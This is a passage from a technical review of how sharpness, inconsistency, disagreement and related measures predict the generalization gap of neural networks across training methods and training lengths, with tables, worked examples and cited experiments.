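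In a more controlled experiment that avoided this problem, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. They varied the learning rate, the strength of a training method that reduces sharpness, data augmentation, and mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels.

Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and mixup settings, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation (tau) was 0.30 for one version of adaptive sharpness and -0.36 for the other; the versions differed in whether the scores were normalized. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even within subgroups, and tau was -0.68 without normalization. Transformers whose sharpness differed by a factor of ten could have the same test error. Twelve definitions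 of sharpness led to similar conclusions.

The subgroups help explain why sharpness succeeded in earlier studies. Jiang and colleagues had left out data augmentation because many networks trained with it couldn't reach the required training loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues also argue that learning rate, batch size and weight decay, which earlier studies commonly varied, change the amount of noise in training. If more noise makes networks flatter and helps them generalize, sharpness will correlate with generalization across these settings. But augmentation can improve a network in other ways that sharpness doesn't capture.

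The correlation between sharpness and test error can reverse when a higher learning rate does harm. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined 72 versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained on a much larger dataset, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Higher learning rates made the networks flatter but also changed more of the robust features from pretraining. On sketches and other unusual images, the flatter networks consistently had higher test error.

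Sharpness also did not predict which seeds would give lower error. Fifty copies of BERT, a language model, were fine-tuned with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On one set of unusual sentence pairs, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation between error and sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

### The best definition depends on the data

The model abx also shows why no single definition of sharpness is likely to work everywhere. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied a larger version in which each input's coefficient is the product of its own pair of weights. With suitable relative scaling and simplified data, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient.

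Suppose one solution has coefficients 1, 0, 0 and 0, and another has coefficients 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The sums are 1 and 2, so the first solution is flatter on average. The largest coefficients are 1 and 0.5, so the second is flatter in the worst case. The first kind of solution tends to generalize better when only a few inputs matter, and the second kind tends to when all inputs matter about equally.

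Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such models on a problem with 200 inputs, 90% of them irrelevant. The suitable average-case measure of sharpness correlated with test loss at a tau of about 0.8, but average-case and worst-case measures could rank the models in opposite orders. Someone who knows that few inputs matter can choose the right definition of sharpness in advance, but nobody knows which property of the data should guide that choice for ImageNet.

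### Some of the flattest networks only memorize

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) prove for a small problem that even the flattest possible two-layer ReLU network that fits the training data perfectly can generalize as badly as possible. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian for a squared-error loss.

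If the hidden units have no bias (a constant added to their input), all the flattest networks generalize once there are enough training examples, and the number needed grows roughly in proportion to d. With a bias, a network can be among the flattest and still fail to generalize. One such network has a separate hidden unit for each training example, which responds only to that example. The network outputs zero on every other input, which is always wrong. With d = 30 and 100 training examples, it is right on 100 of about a billion possible inputs. Another network, exactly as flat, uses four hidden units to compute the correct product for every input.

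The reason lies in a formula for the trace. When a network fits all n training examples perfectly,

Trace = (2/n) × sum over training examples of ‖gradient of the output with respect to the weights‖²

Wen and colleagues show that each squared gradient in this problem is at least 2√(d + 1). Both networks reach this minimum, so both have a trace of 4√31, or about 22.3. The formula uses only the training examples, so the trace doesn't reflect what the network does on other inputs. Comparing seeds wouldn't identify the memorizing network either, because two such networks agree on almost all new inputs, where both output zero.

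Wen and colleagues tested whether training methods that reduce sharpness fail when some of the flattest networks only memorize the training data. They used sharpness-aware minimization, which searches for weights whose neighbors also have low loss. In the network with a bias, it found a flatter solution than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, but one that generalized much worse. They then added a simplified form of layer normalization, which rescales each example's hidden values to a fixed length. The same training method now generalized almost perfectly, even though the flattest networks still included ones that only memorize. Its success must therefore depend on something besides low sharpness, such as which of the equally flat solutions it reaches.

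### Measures that change when test error does not

Zhang and Louis instead ask whether a measure stays constant when generalization does. They found that measures related to sharpness have problems similar to those described earlier for the path norm.

One of these is the PAC-Bayes bound based on ‖w‖ and σ, with its smaller terms included. Zhang and Louis trained a network with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. As they corrupted more of the training labels, the bound rose from about 3.6 to 4.7, as it should. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, the bound stayed near 8, falling slightly and then rising again. With stochastic gradient descent at the original learning rate, it stayed at about 12 to 13. Changing the optimizer moved the bound far more than corrupting the labels did. The bound was also nearly the same for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10,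 although the networks' test errors on them differed clearly.

Another test used networks in which normalization makes the overall scale of the weights irrelevant. Zhang and Louis prove that raising the learning rate exponentially and adjusting the weight decay can make the weights grow while the network computes the same function at every step as it would under the original settings. In experiments based on this idea, the PAC-Bayes measures grew by many orders of magnitude while test error barely changed. Plain curvature shrinks as the weights grow in such networks. Making all the weights ten times larger divides every eigenvalue of the Hessian by 100 without changing the function.

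To compare measures, they took pairs of runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point and calculated how much each measure typically differed within a pair. The table gives the median of this difference over six combinations of network and dataset, converted to a ratio.

| Measure | Typical ratio between runs with similar test error |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 |
| Flatness, relative to weight size | 1.3 |
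| Flatness, absolute | 1.5 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Product of the sizes of all layers' weights | about 10²⁰ |

By this standard, flatness is much less fragile than the path norm, and measuring it relative to weight size helps. But a low ratio doesn't make a measure useful. The number of weights scores perfectly because it is the same for every run of a given network. The ratio also depends on how the measure is expressed. Taking the square root of a measure turns a ratio of 2.9 into 1.7 but leaves its ranking of networks, and therefore Kendall's tau, unchanged.

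Zhang and Louis agree with the objection that a measure should respond to the optimizer, because the optimizer affects which solution a network reaches, but they say it should respond only when the predictions change. They also report reversals in measures corrected for scale, in reply to the objection that careful definitions, such as adaptive sharpness, remove most of the fragility.

Their tests did not include measures that compare predictions between seeds, such as disagreement and inconsistency. These measures avoid part of the problem because they depend only on the outputs, so rescaling the weights without changing the function can't affect them.

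Inconsistency can rise when networks become more confident without changing their answers. This is a problem for predicting the gap in error, but less of one for predicting the gap in loss, which also depends on confidence.

Changes in the scale of the weights do not affect measures based on seeds, but ordinary training choices can. In Theisen and colleagues' experiments, for example, the ratio of disagreement to test error changed with width. These measures therefore still need the same tests with different optimizers and learning rates.

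## How does each measure behave as training gets longer?

Longer training usually lowers a network's test error but widens its generalization gap. A single measure can't track both, so comparing runs of increasing length shows which one it tracks.

### Runs of up to 2,000 epochs

In 2023, Johnson and Zhang measured inconsistency, instability and disagreement in training runs of many lengths. At first they varied only the length and the learning rate.

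| | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small residual network, 1.5 million weights | ResNet-50, 24 million weights |
| Images in each training set | 4,000 | 120,000, about a tenth of the full set |
| Training length | 25 to 2,000 epochs | 10 to 200 epochs |
| Learning rates | Four, from 0.005 to 0.05 | Four, from 1/64 to 1/8 |
| Batch size | 64 | 512 |
| Networks per training procedure | 32 | 16 |

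Each combination of training length and learning rate counts as a separate training procedure. The learning rate stayed constant within each run. If it had declined on a schedule, a 100-epoch run would not have matched the first half of a 200-epoch run, and the effect of length would have been hard to separate from the effect of the schedule.

At least half of the CIFAR-10 networks fit their training images almost perfectly, while the median training error on ImageNet was 23.5%. The ImageNet runs therefore mostly show how the measures behave before a network has fit its data, and many of the CIFAR-10 runs show how they behave afterward.

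### Inconsistency rises while disagreement falls

The contrast between inconsistency and disagreement is clearest in one series of ImageNet runs. As training got longer, the gap in loss (about 0.4 to 1.6) mostly rose, and inconsistency (about 0.1 to 0.35) rose with it. Test error (about 70% to 40%) fell, and disagreement (about 22% to 32%) fell with it, rising only at the end.

The longer runs had lower disagreement and lower test error but a larger generalization gap, so the falling disagreement alone could be mistaken for a sign of better generalization. Disagreement also underestimated test error by at least 8 percentage points at every training length. These networks still made many training errors, whereas the studies that found disagreement equal to test error had used networks with almost none.

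Johnson and Zhang attribute the contrast to confidence, which disagreement does not measure. In the earlier example, two seeds differ first by a tiny margin and later by a wide one, but their disagreement is the same both times.

A short calculation shows why confidence would push inconsistency and the gap in the same direction. Suppose that two networks choose different classes for an image. Each gives almost all the probability to its own choice and a small probability ε to the other's. Then

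KL divergence between the networks ≈ ln(1/ε)

If one of the networks is right, the other's cross-entropy loss is also ln(1/ε). When ε shrinks from 0.01 to 0.001, both quantities grow from about 4.6 to 6.9. The same growth in confidence lowers the loss on training images, because the network gets most of them right. The gap and the inconsistency can therefore both rise even if the networks disagree on fewer images.

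The calculation doesn't explain why disagreement rose at the end. Overfitting may be the reason. Johnson and Zhang note that models with zero training error did not always perform best in their ImageNet experiments.

### Noise from the last training steps

Inconsistency also depends on how a run ends. At a constant learning rate, the weights never come to rest, because each random batch pushes them in a slightly different direction. In a valley with curvature λ, suppose that random error with variance σ² affects each gradient. After many steps with learning rate η, the weights are scattered around the bottom of the valley with variance

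ησ² / (λ(2 − ηλ))

For small steps, the variance of the weights around a minimum is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so raising the rate from 0.005 to 0.05 makes the variance about ten times larger. Two networks in the same valley then end up further apart, and their predictions differ more, even if their generalization gaps are the same. Johnson and Zhang call this effect of the last steps "final randomness".

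There are two common ways to reduce it. One is to let the learning rate shrink to zero by the end of training, which also shrinks the variance in the formula to zero. The other is iterate averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights and uses it as the final network. After each step, Johnson and Zhang updated the average as follows:

New average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × current weights

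This mostly reflects the last thousand steps or so, which is about 16 epochs in the CIFAR runs and four in the ImageNet runs.

With iterate averaging, the sum of inconsistency and instability rose and fell with the generalization gap on all three datasets, whether or not the training procedures shared a learning rate. Without averaging, the sum followed the gap only among procedures with the same learning rate, and higher learning rates gave larger sums for the same gap.

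The excess came from inconsistency, since the learning rate hardly affected instability. This makes sense because instability compares predictions averaged over seeds, which cancels much of the noise from the last steps. On ImageNet, inconsistency was about 0.5 to 2 without iterate averaging and below about 0.6 with it, although the generalization gap reached similar values in both cases.

This failure is consistent with Johnson and Zhang's theorem, because training noise raises inconsistency but lowers the mutual information between the weights and the data.

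Iterate averaging also lowers training error, which on CIFAR-100 averaged 4.7% with it and 18.2% without it. Procedures that perform well in practice usually average the weights or reduce the learning rate to nearly zero, so the requirement of low final randomness rules out few procedures that people would want to use. But it means that comparing the inconsistency of two noisy, unfinished runs with different learning rates can be misleading.

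### Why the earliest networks are a special case

In their main analysis, Johnson and Zhang left out networks with a training loss above 0.3 on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 or 3.0 on ImageNet, to limit the influence of the random initial weights.

A network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.3 with ten classes, 4.6 with a hundred and 6.9 with a thousand. The limit for CIFAR-10 is far enough below 2.3 to also exclude networks that have learned a good deal, so the results without exclusions are important too.

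Accuracy can also vary a lot between runs early in training. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 twice, changing a single initial weight between runs by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three epochs, one network was 41.3% accurate and the other 30.9%. After 500 epochs, both were about 90% accurate.

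Long training removed most of that difference in accuracy, but the networks still made different mistakes. In groups of 100 runs that varied all the random draws, pairs of finished networks disagreed on 10.7% of test images on average, close to their test error of 10%.

Summers and Dinneen also kept runs identical for varying numbers of epochs before letting their random draws differ. Final accuracy varied almost as much when the draws began to differ after 50 epochs as when they differed from the start, and the variation shrank only gradually with later starting points. This need not conflict with Kwok and colleagues' finding that sensitivity to tiny perturbations fades quickly, because letting the draws differ for the rest of the run can change a network more than a single perturbation does.

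### Rank correlations across training procedures

Johnson and Zhang then compared a wider set of procedures, all with low final randomness. They added a schedule that gradually lowers the learning rate to zero and varied settings such as weight decay and batch size. On CIFAR-10, they also varied the network and removed data augmentation. The table shows Kendall's tau for one network per procedure, averaged over four repetitions.

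| Dataset | Training loss allowed | Inconsistency with gap | Disagreement with gap | Inconsistency with test error | Disagreement with test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Any | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | Up to 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | Up to 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | Any | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | Up to 2.0 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
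| CIFAR-100 | Up to 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet | Any | 0.92 | 0.47 | -0.20 | 0.25 |
| ImageNet | Up to 3.0 | 0.92 | 0.65 | -0.10 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet | Up to 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

When all networks were included, inconsistency tracked the generalization gap better than disagreement did on every dataset, while disagreement tracked test error better. On ImageNet, the ranking by inconsistency was slightly negatively correlated with the ranking by test error.

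Disagreement caught up as a predictor of the gap when Johnson and Zhang removed networks with high training loss. On ImageNet, its tau rose from 0.47 to 0.80. Networks with low training loss tended to be more confident on new images, which brings disagreement closer to inconsistency. Removing networks with high training loss also brings the gap closer to the test loss.

Disagreement ranked training procedures by test error much less reliably on ImageNet than on the small images of the CIFAR datasets. In the ImageNet series described earlier, disagreement and test error fell together for most of the training, but across many procedures their tau was never above 0.25.

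These results are for the gap in loss. For the gap in error on ImageNet, with no networks excluded, inconsistency had a tau of 0.91 and disagreement had 0.46. On CIFAR-10, inconsistency had 0.57 and disagreement had 0.60. Most of the CIFAR-10 networks had almost no training error, so their gap in error was nearly the same as their test error, which disagreement tracks well.

Training length could explain part of the high correlations. In the ImageNet comparison, training error ranged from 0.1% to 59% even after the first round of exclusions. Longer runs fit the data better and tend to have larger gaps, so any quantity that grows with training would rank these networks fairly well. Jiang and colleagues had stopped all their runs at the same training loss to avoid this problem.

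Johnson and Zhang compared inconsistency with two baselines, random numbers and a rule of thumb based on batch size, weight decay, learning rate and data augmentation. The rule's tau with the generalization gap was 0.32 to 0.37 when they included all the networks. Neither baseline used training length or training loss, so the comparison doesn't show how much inconsistency would add to a prediction based on those two.

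They also calculated the controlled score of Jiang and colleagues, which compares networks that differ in only one setting. On ImageNet, inconsistency scored 0.73 and disagreement 0.53. The standard deviation for inconsistency was 0.17 across the four repetitions. On CIFAR-10, inconsistency scored 0.60 and disagreement 0.54. Inconsistency still did better, but by less than in the pooled results for ImageNet.

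Late in some CIFAR runs, the generalization gap began to fall after rising, and the sum of inconsistency and instability fell with it. This is the best evidence that inconsistency does more than grow with training, because a count of epochs would have kept rising. Weight decay may have contributed to the decline, since it also made the training loss rise again in some of the runs.

### Sharpness rises, levels off and falls

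Sharpness changes differently from inconsistency and disagreement as training gets longer. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. When gradient descent used all the training examples at every step, this eigenvalue tended to rise until it reached a ceiling.

Cohen and colleagues trained a 19-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with a method that imitates infinitely small steps, which removes the ceiling on sharpness. By the time the network classified 99% of its training images correctly, its sharpness had risen from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Sharpness rose less in wide or shallow networks and on easy datasets. Cohen and colleagues did not know why sharpness rises and made no claim about its connection with generalization.

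With ordinary steps, sharpness levels off near 2/η, the stability limit described earlier. The 19-layer network could finish training in 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16, where the limit is 12.5. Keeping sharpness below 2/η throughout would have required a learning rate below 0.0009 and more than 16,000 steps. At practical learning rates, the sharpness of networks like this one therefore reaches the limit during training.

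In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. Sharpness, which had been hovering around 200, immediately began to rise again and stopped near the new ceiling of 300. Lowering the learning rate partway through a run can therefore raise sharpness by half, regardless of what happens to the gap.

When training uses small random batches, sharpness has no such exact upper limit and doesn't always settle at a fixed value. Larger steps and smaller batches still lead to lower sharpness.

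With cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually falls near the end of training. For two classes, let p be the probability a network gives to the correct class of a training example. The curvature that this example contributes is approximately

p(1 − p) × ‖gradient of the score with respect to the weights‖²

The factor p(1 − p) is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logit, the raw score that the network turns into a probability. It falls about 24-fold, from 0.24 at p = 0.6 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. If the squared gradient grew tenfold over the same period, the product of the two would fall by more than half.

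Cohen and colleagues saw sharpness fall late in training in a network that used cross-entropy loss to distinguish airplanes from cars. As the network grew more confident, p(1 − p) shrank, which lowered the sharpness even though the gradient part was still growing. Squared-error loss has no factor that shrinks with confidence, so sharpness doesn't fall at the end in the same way. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) also reports a late fall for cross-entropy but not for squared error. The overall size of the weights kept growing in those runs.

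The late fall in sharpness is a problem for predicting the gap in loss, because that gap can keep growing as the network's confidence rises. This happened in the 4,000-epoch run by Soudry and colleagues. They did not report sharpness, but the formula suggests that it would tend to fall while the gap was growing.

### Measurements of sharpness beside the gap

Experiments with weight decay test this idea, because weight decay limits how much the weights, and therefore confidence, can grow. In *Flatness is a False Friend*, Granziol (2020) trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits for 1,000 epochs with three strengths of weight decay.

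| Weight decay | Validation accuracy | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.48% | 12.26 |
| 0.0001 | 94.00% | 14.17 |
| 0.0005 | 94.08% | 15.84 |

The sharper solutions were slightly more accurate. In a network with one hidden layer, weight decay reduced the gap between training and held-out accuracy from about 2.5 percentage points to roughly zero, while the network's overall curvature, measured by the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, rose from 0.12 to 0.16.

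Jiang and colleagues had found the opposite for weight decay, with a tau of 0.74 between relative sharpness and the gap. A likely reason is that they stopped every run at the same training loss, which kept the networks' confidence on the training data similar. Granziol trained for a fixed number of epochs, so confidence could differ. If this explanation is right, sharpness predicts the gap better among networks with equal training loss than among networks trained for the same number of epochs.

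Granziol also found that combining an adaptive optimizer with iterate averaging could produce a network 30 times sharper than one trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, but with better results on new data. Iterate averaging helps inconsistency track the generalization gap. This result suggests that it doesn't help sharpness track the gap, although the change of optimizer may also have contributed.

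Grokking is a more extreme test. The network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly gets almost all of it right. The gap between training and test error shrinks from very large to almost zero while training error stays near zero.

Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, trained small transformers on 30% of the possible pairs to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97 or 113. Runs used weight decay, sharpness-aware minimization, both, or neither. The table shows average results for a one-layer transformer with division by 113. It includes the relative flatness measure discussed below, for which lower values mean flatter networks.

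| Training method | Validation accuracy | Largest eigenvalue | Relative flatness measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31% | 0.0021 | 48 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 42% | 0.00003 | 0.3 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 0.055 | 9.2 |
| Both | 100% | 1.3 | 1,562 |

The networks that only memorized had by far the lowest eigenvalues. Across all settings, none of the 180 runs that used sharpness-aware minimization alone learned to generalize, while 99% of the 200 runs that used weight decay did. Measured sharpness varied widely between seeds, sometimes by more than its average, but the differences between methods were often much larger.

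Networks trained with both weight decay and sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks flat solutions, generalized up to four times sooner, counted in epochs, than networks trained with weight decay alone. Harwani concludes that seeking flat solutions can speed up the transition to generalization but can't cause it alone.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) viewed flatness more favorably in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. They followed two-layer transformers through a million training steps. Their relative flatness measure, for which lower values mean flatter solutions, stayed high while the networks memorized and dropped sharply around the time they began to generalize. In other experiments, penalizing flat solutions delayed generalization, even in image networks that don't normally show grokking.

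Their measure combines the curvature in the last layer with the size of its weights. In the version Harwani calculated, one factor is 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. For two classes, this factor equals 2p(1 − p), so it also shrinks as confidence grows. Harwani points out that the measure can change with confidence or scale even if the predicted classes stay the same.

Different measures can rank the same networks in opposite orders. In the table, networks trained with weight decay were sharper than unregularized ones by the largest eigenvalue but flatter by relative flatness, as Han and colleagues would expect. But the networks trained with both methods generalized with a relative flatness value of 1,562, compared with 48 for the unregularized networks that only memorized. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a low value is necessary for generalization. The delays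 that Han and colleagues caused show only that steering training away from flat solutions can hurt.

### When test error falls, rises and falls again

Some long training runs show epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) shows this for a five-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training labels replaced by random ones. Such runs are useful for testing a measure, because one that only rises or only falls during training can't track test error throughout.

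Epochwise double descent depends strongly on wrong labels. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) compared networks of different widths with up to 10% random labels, averaging over ten seeds. Without added label noise, test error fell steadily at every width. A small peak began to appear at 2.5% noise. In wide networks with moderate noise, test error was lowest at the end of training, while with 10% noise it was lowest before the peak. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also found that double descent disappeared without wrong labels.

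Papers explain the curve in different ways. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* explains it as the sum of two U-shaped error curves that reach their lowest points at different times. *Two Speeds of Learning* describes two stages. While test error rises, the network's internal representation of the images gets worse. As test error falls again, the wrong labels increasingly dominate the updates to the layer that turns this representation into an answer.

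Wrong training labels also change the gap. In the following invented example, 20% of the training labels are wrong and all the test labels are right.

| Stage | Training error | Test error | Gap in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network has learned mostly from correct labels | 30% | 15% | -15 points |
| It has memorized most of the wrong labels | 2% | 28% | 26 points |
| Test error has recovered | 0% | 20% | 20 points |

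The gap starts out negative because the network's correct answers on mislabeled training images count as errors. It then rises and falls with test error, so a measure could track both during this part of training.

Disagreement seems to rise when test error does. Stern, Shwartz and Weinshall (2023), in *United We Stand*, prove this for groups of linear regression models under some simplifying assumptions. The variance of the models' errors increases when they all overfit at once, meaning that the training step that lowers each model's training loss points away from the step that would lower its test loss.

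In many groups of deep networks trained on data with wrong labels, most mistakes on test images were made by only a minority of the group, so a majority vote could correct them. The vote helped much more when the networks overfit heavily. On harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, more of the networks made the same mistakes, which disagreement can't reveal.

Stern and colleagues also used the history of each run. Correct predictions tended to persist across epochs and networks, while wrong ones varied more, so they chose the class that the networks had predicted most often during training. This removed the harm from overfitting in almost all their experiments, except when label noise was extreme.

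Disagreement may not equal the test error when training labels are wrong, even if it rises and falls at the right times. Nakkiran and Bansal's pattern implies that networks trained on separate data disagree about as often as they differ from labels with mistakes like those in the training set. Suppose a network has a test error of 25% on correct CIFAR-10 labels. If we replaced 20% of those labels with random wrong classes, the network would differ from about 39% of them. Disagreement near 39% would greatly overestimate the real test error, whereas in most of the failures described earlier it was too low.

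The evidence for inconsistency is weaker. Johnson and Zhang did not add wrong labels to their training data, and their theorem assumes that training and test examples come from the same source, which isn't true if only the training labels are wrong. The gap does change direction late in their CIFAR runs, which is encouraging, but the reversal is much milder than double descent.

In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) kept the weights fixed and measured how fast the training loss changes when the input image changes slightly. This kind of sharpness did follow the double descent of test error, although the training loss did not, and its peaks were highest around mislabeled images. After long training, large networks confidently predicted its wrong label even for altered versions of a mislabeled image, so the loss around that image was smooth.

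This result doesn't apply to sharpness in the weights, which can fall late in training simply because the network's confidence grows. Gamba and colleagues also found cases where smoother networks did not generalize better.

The table below shows how each quantity typically changes as training gets longer. It assumes correct labels, cross-entropy loss and little randomness at the end of training, except in the row on wrong labels.

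| Quantity | Early in training | Midway | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in loss | Near zero, then rises | Rises | Often keeps rising, but sometimes turns down |
| Test error | Falls quickly | Falls more slowly | Levels off or rises slightly |
| Test error with many wrong training labels | Falls | Rises | Can fall again |
| Disagreement | High because the networks have learned little | Falls with test error | Levels off or turns up |
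| Inconsistency | Partly reflects the random initial weights | Rises with the gap | Follows the gap, including some downturns |
| Sharpness (largest eigenvalue) | Rises | Levels off at a height that depends on the learning rate | Falls as confidence grows |

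## Which predicts the gap better across training methods, inconsistency or sharpness?

In 2023, Johnson and Zhang measured inconsistency and sharpness on the same networks and concluded that inconsistency is the more reliable indicator of the generalization gap. Much of the other evidence on the two measures comes from separate experiments on different networks.

### Ten cases and four training objectives

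Johnson and Zhang used ten combinations of dataset and network, or cases. In each case, they trained networks with four objectives.

| Objective | What training tries to lower |
|---|---|
| Standard | The cross-entropy loss |
| Consistency-encouraging | The loss, plus a penalty on differences between the predictions of two networks trained side by side |
| Flatness-encouraging | The highest loss within a short distance of the current weights |
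| Both | The flatness objective, plus the penalty on differences |

Some cases had more than four training procedures, for a total of 52. With four networks per procedure, this made 208 networks.

To score a measure, Johnson and Zhang left out one network at a time and fitted a straight line relating the measure to the gap in loss for the other networks in the same case. They then used the line to predict the left-out network's gap. A predictor with no useful information has an error of about 1 on their scale. The table shows the range of errors across the ten cases.

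| Measure | Data it was computed on | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Unlabeled held-out inputs | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Per-example sharpness | Labeled training data | 0.21 to 0.98 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Labeled training data | 0.50 to 1.00 |

Per-example sharpness, which uses the worst change of the weights for each example separately, ranged from nearly as good as inconsistency at predicting the gap to useless. The largest eigenvalue, even in its best case, predicted the gap less well than inconsistency did in its worst.

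### Sharpness on held-out data

Johnson and Zhang computed inconsistency on new inputs but sharpness on training examples, which may have favored inconsistency for reasons unrelated to comparing seeds. They therefore repeated the comparison with sharpness computed on labeled held-out data. Sharpness then predicted the gap better than inconsistency on CIFAR-10 and on Cars, a dataset of photographs labeled by car model, but not in the other cases.

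The rerun gave sharpness an advantage of its own, because the labels reveal the network's mistakes. For two classes and a small change of length ρ,

Per-example sharpness ≈ ρ × (1 − p) × ‖gradient of the score with respect to the weights‖

where p is the probability of the correct class. The factor 1 − p is 0.01 when the network is confidently right and 0.99 when it is confidently wrong. Averaged over held-out examples, sharpness therefore partly reflects the test loss, which is one of the two quantities that make up the gap. Inconsistency has no access to the labels, so its lead in the remaining cases is impressive. The two defeats matter less in practice than in theory, since anyone who has labeled held-out data can measure the gap directly.

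### Few networks, in clusters

The 208 networks provide less evidence than 208 independent observations would. An average case has about 21 networks from about five procedures. Networks from the same procedure tend to have similar gaps and similar values of each measure, so a case is closer to five independent observations than to 21. A coincidence in all ten cases is unlikely, but the same four objectives appear in every case, so if one of them has an unusual effect on a measure, that effect could repeat in all ten.

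The way Johnson and Zhang left out networks also makes prediction easier. When they removed one network, the other three from the same procedure stayed in the fit. An invented example shows how much this can help. Four procedures each have four identical networks. Three of the procedures have values of 0, 1 and 2 on some measure, and their gaps equal those values. The fourth has a value of 6 but a gap of only 3.

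| What is left out | Predicted gap for the fourth procedure | Actual gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of its networks | 3.28 | 3 | 0.28 |
| All four of its networks | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The fit includes other models trained by the same method as the one being predicted, and they move the line closer to the right answer. The same is true for sharpness, so this doesn't explain why inconsistency did better. But the error of 0.09 to 0.27 doesn't show how accurate predictions would be for a training method absent from the fit, which is what someone trying a new method would want to know. Leaving all of a method's models out of the fit and then predicting their gaps would test that.

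A straight line can also predict the gap poorly from a measure that ranks networks well. Suppose a measure takes the values 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for networks with gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its Kendall's tau is 1, but a line fitted to the first three networks predicts a gap of about 18 for the fourth. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem and relies mainly on rankings. Sharpness can vary by orders of magnitude, so a linear predictor may understate how well sharpness ranks networks.

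### When training targets the measure

Two of the four objectives penalize inconsistency and two penalize sharpness, so the comparison depends partly on how well each penalty works, as these invented values show.

| Objective | Gap | Inconsistency | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Flatness-encouraging | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Consistency-encouraging | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
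| Both | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 |

Each penalty lowers its own target and reduces the gap. A linear fit on inconsistency accounts for 96% of the variance in the gap, while one on sharpness accounts for only 19%, although sharpness orders five of the six pairs correctly. The sharpness fit is poor because the flatness penalty lowers sharpness a lot but barely lowers the gap. With a gentler flatness penalty, the sharpness fit could have been much better.

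Cheng and colleagues distinguish between quantities that help as a training penalty and quantities that explain why some networks generalize better than others. Weight decay, for example, often improves test results, yet the size of the weights can change without affecting the network's function. A quantity that works as a penalty in some settings may therefore not rank networks well in general. Johnson and Zhang's design makes it hard to tell these two roles apart.

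If a penalty that lowers inconsistency also shrinks the gap, that is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation between networks that happen to differ. But the penalty may also work by discouraging confidence, which could reduce both inconsistency and test loss even if the networks make just as many mistakes.

Johnson and Zhang's claim is therefore well supported for these four objectives, and the held-out rerun strengthens it. The claim is less secure for other changes to training. In the 2019 comparison by Jiang and colleagues, sharpness did best when the learning rate, depth or weight decay varied, and the ten cases provide little evidence about whether inconsistency would beat it under those changes.

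### Local inconsistency needs only one network

Inconsistency has a practical disadvantage in that it requires at least two trained networks. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization*, propose a substitute that needs only one. Instead of comparing the network with a sibling, they compare it with slightly altered copies of itself and look for the alteration that changes its predictions most. For a network with weights w,

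Local inconsistency = largest average of KL(f(w, x) ‖ f(w + δ, x)) over inputs x, for any change δ of length ρ or less

This resembles worst-case sharpness, but it measures the change in the predictions rather than the rise in loss, so it needs no labels. For small ρ,

Local inconsistency ≈ (ρ²/2) × largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix

The Fisher matrix describes how strongly the predicted probabilities react to changes in the weights. With two classes, each input adds p(1 − p) × ‖gradient of the score‖² to the matrix's trace. The approximate formula for the curvature of the loss contains the same expression. It does not depend on the label because p(1 − p) has the same value whichever class is correct.

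For example, suppose a network has one weight, gives one class a probability of 0.9, and has a score that changes by the same amount as the weight. The Fisher matrix is then the single number 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For ρ = 0.1, the approximation gives a local inconsistency of 0.00045, and the exact value is 0.00046.

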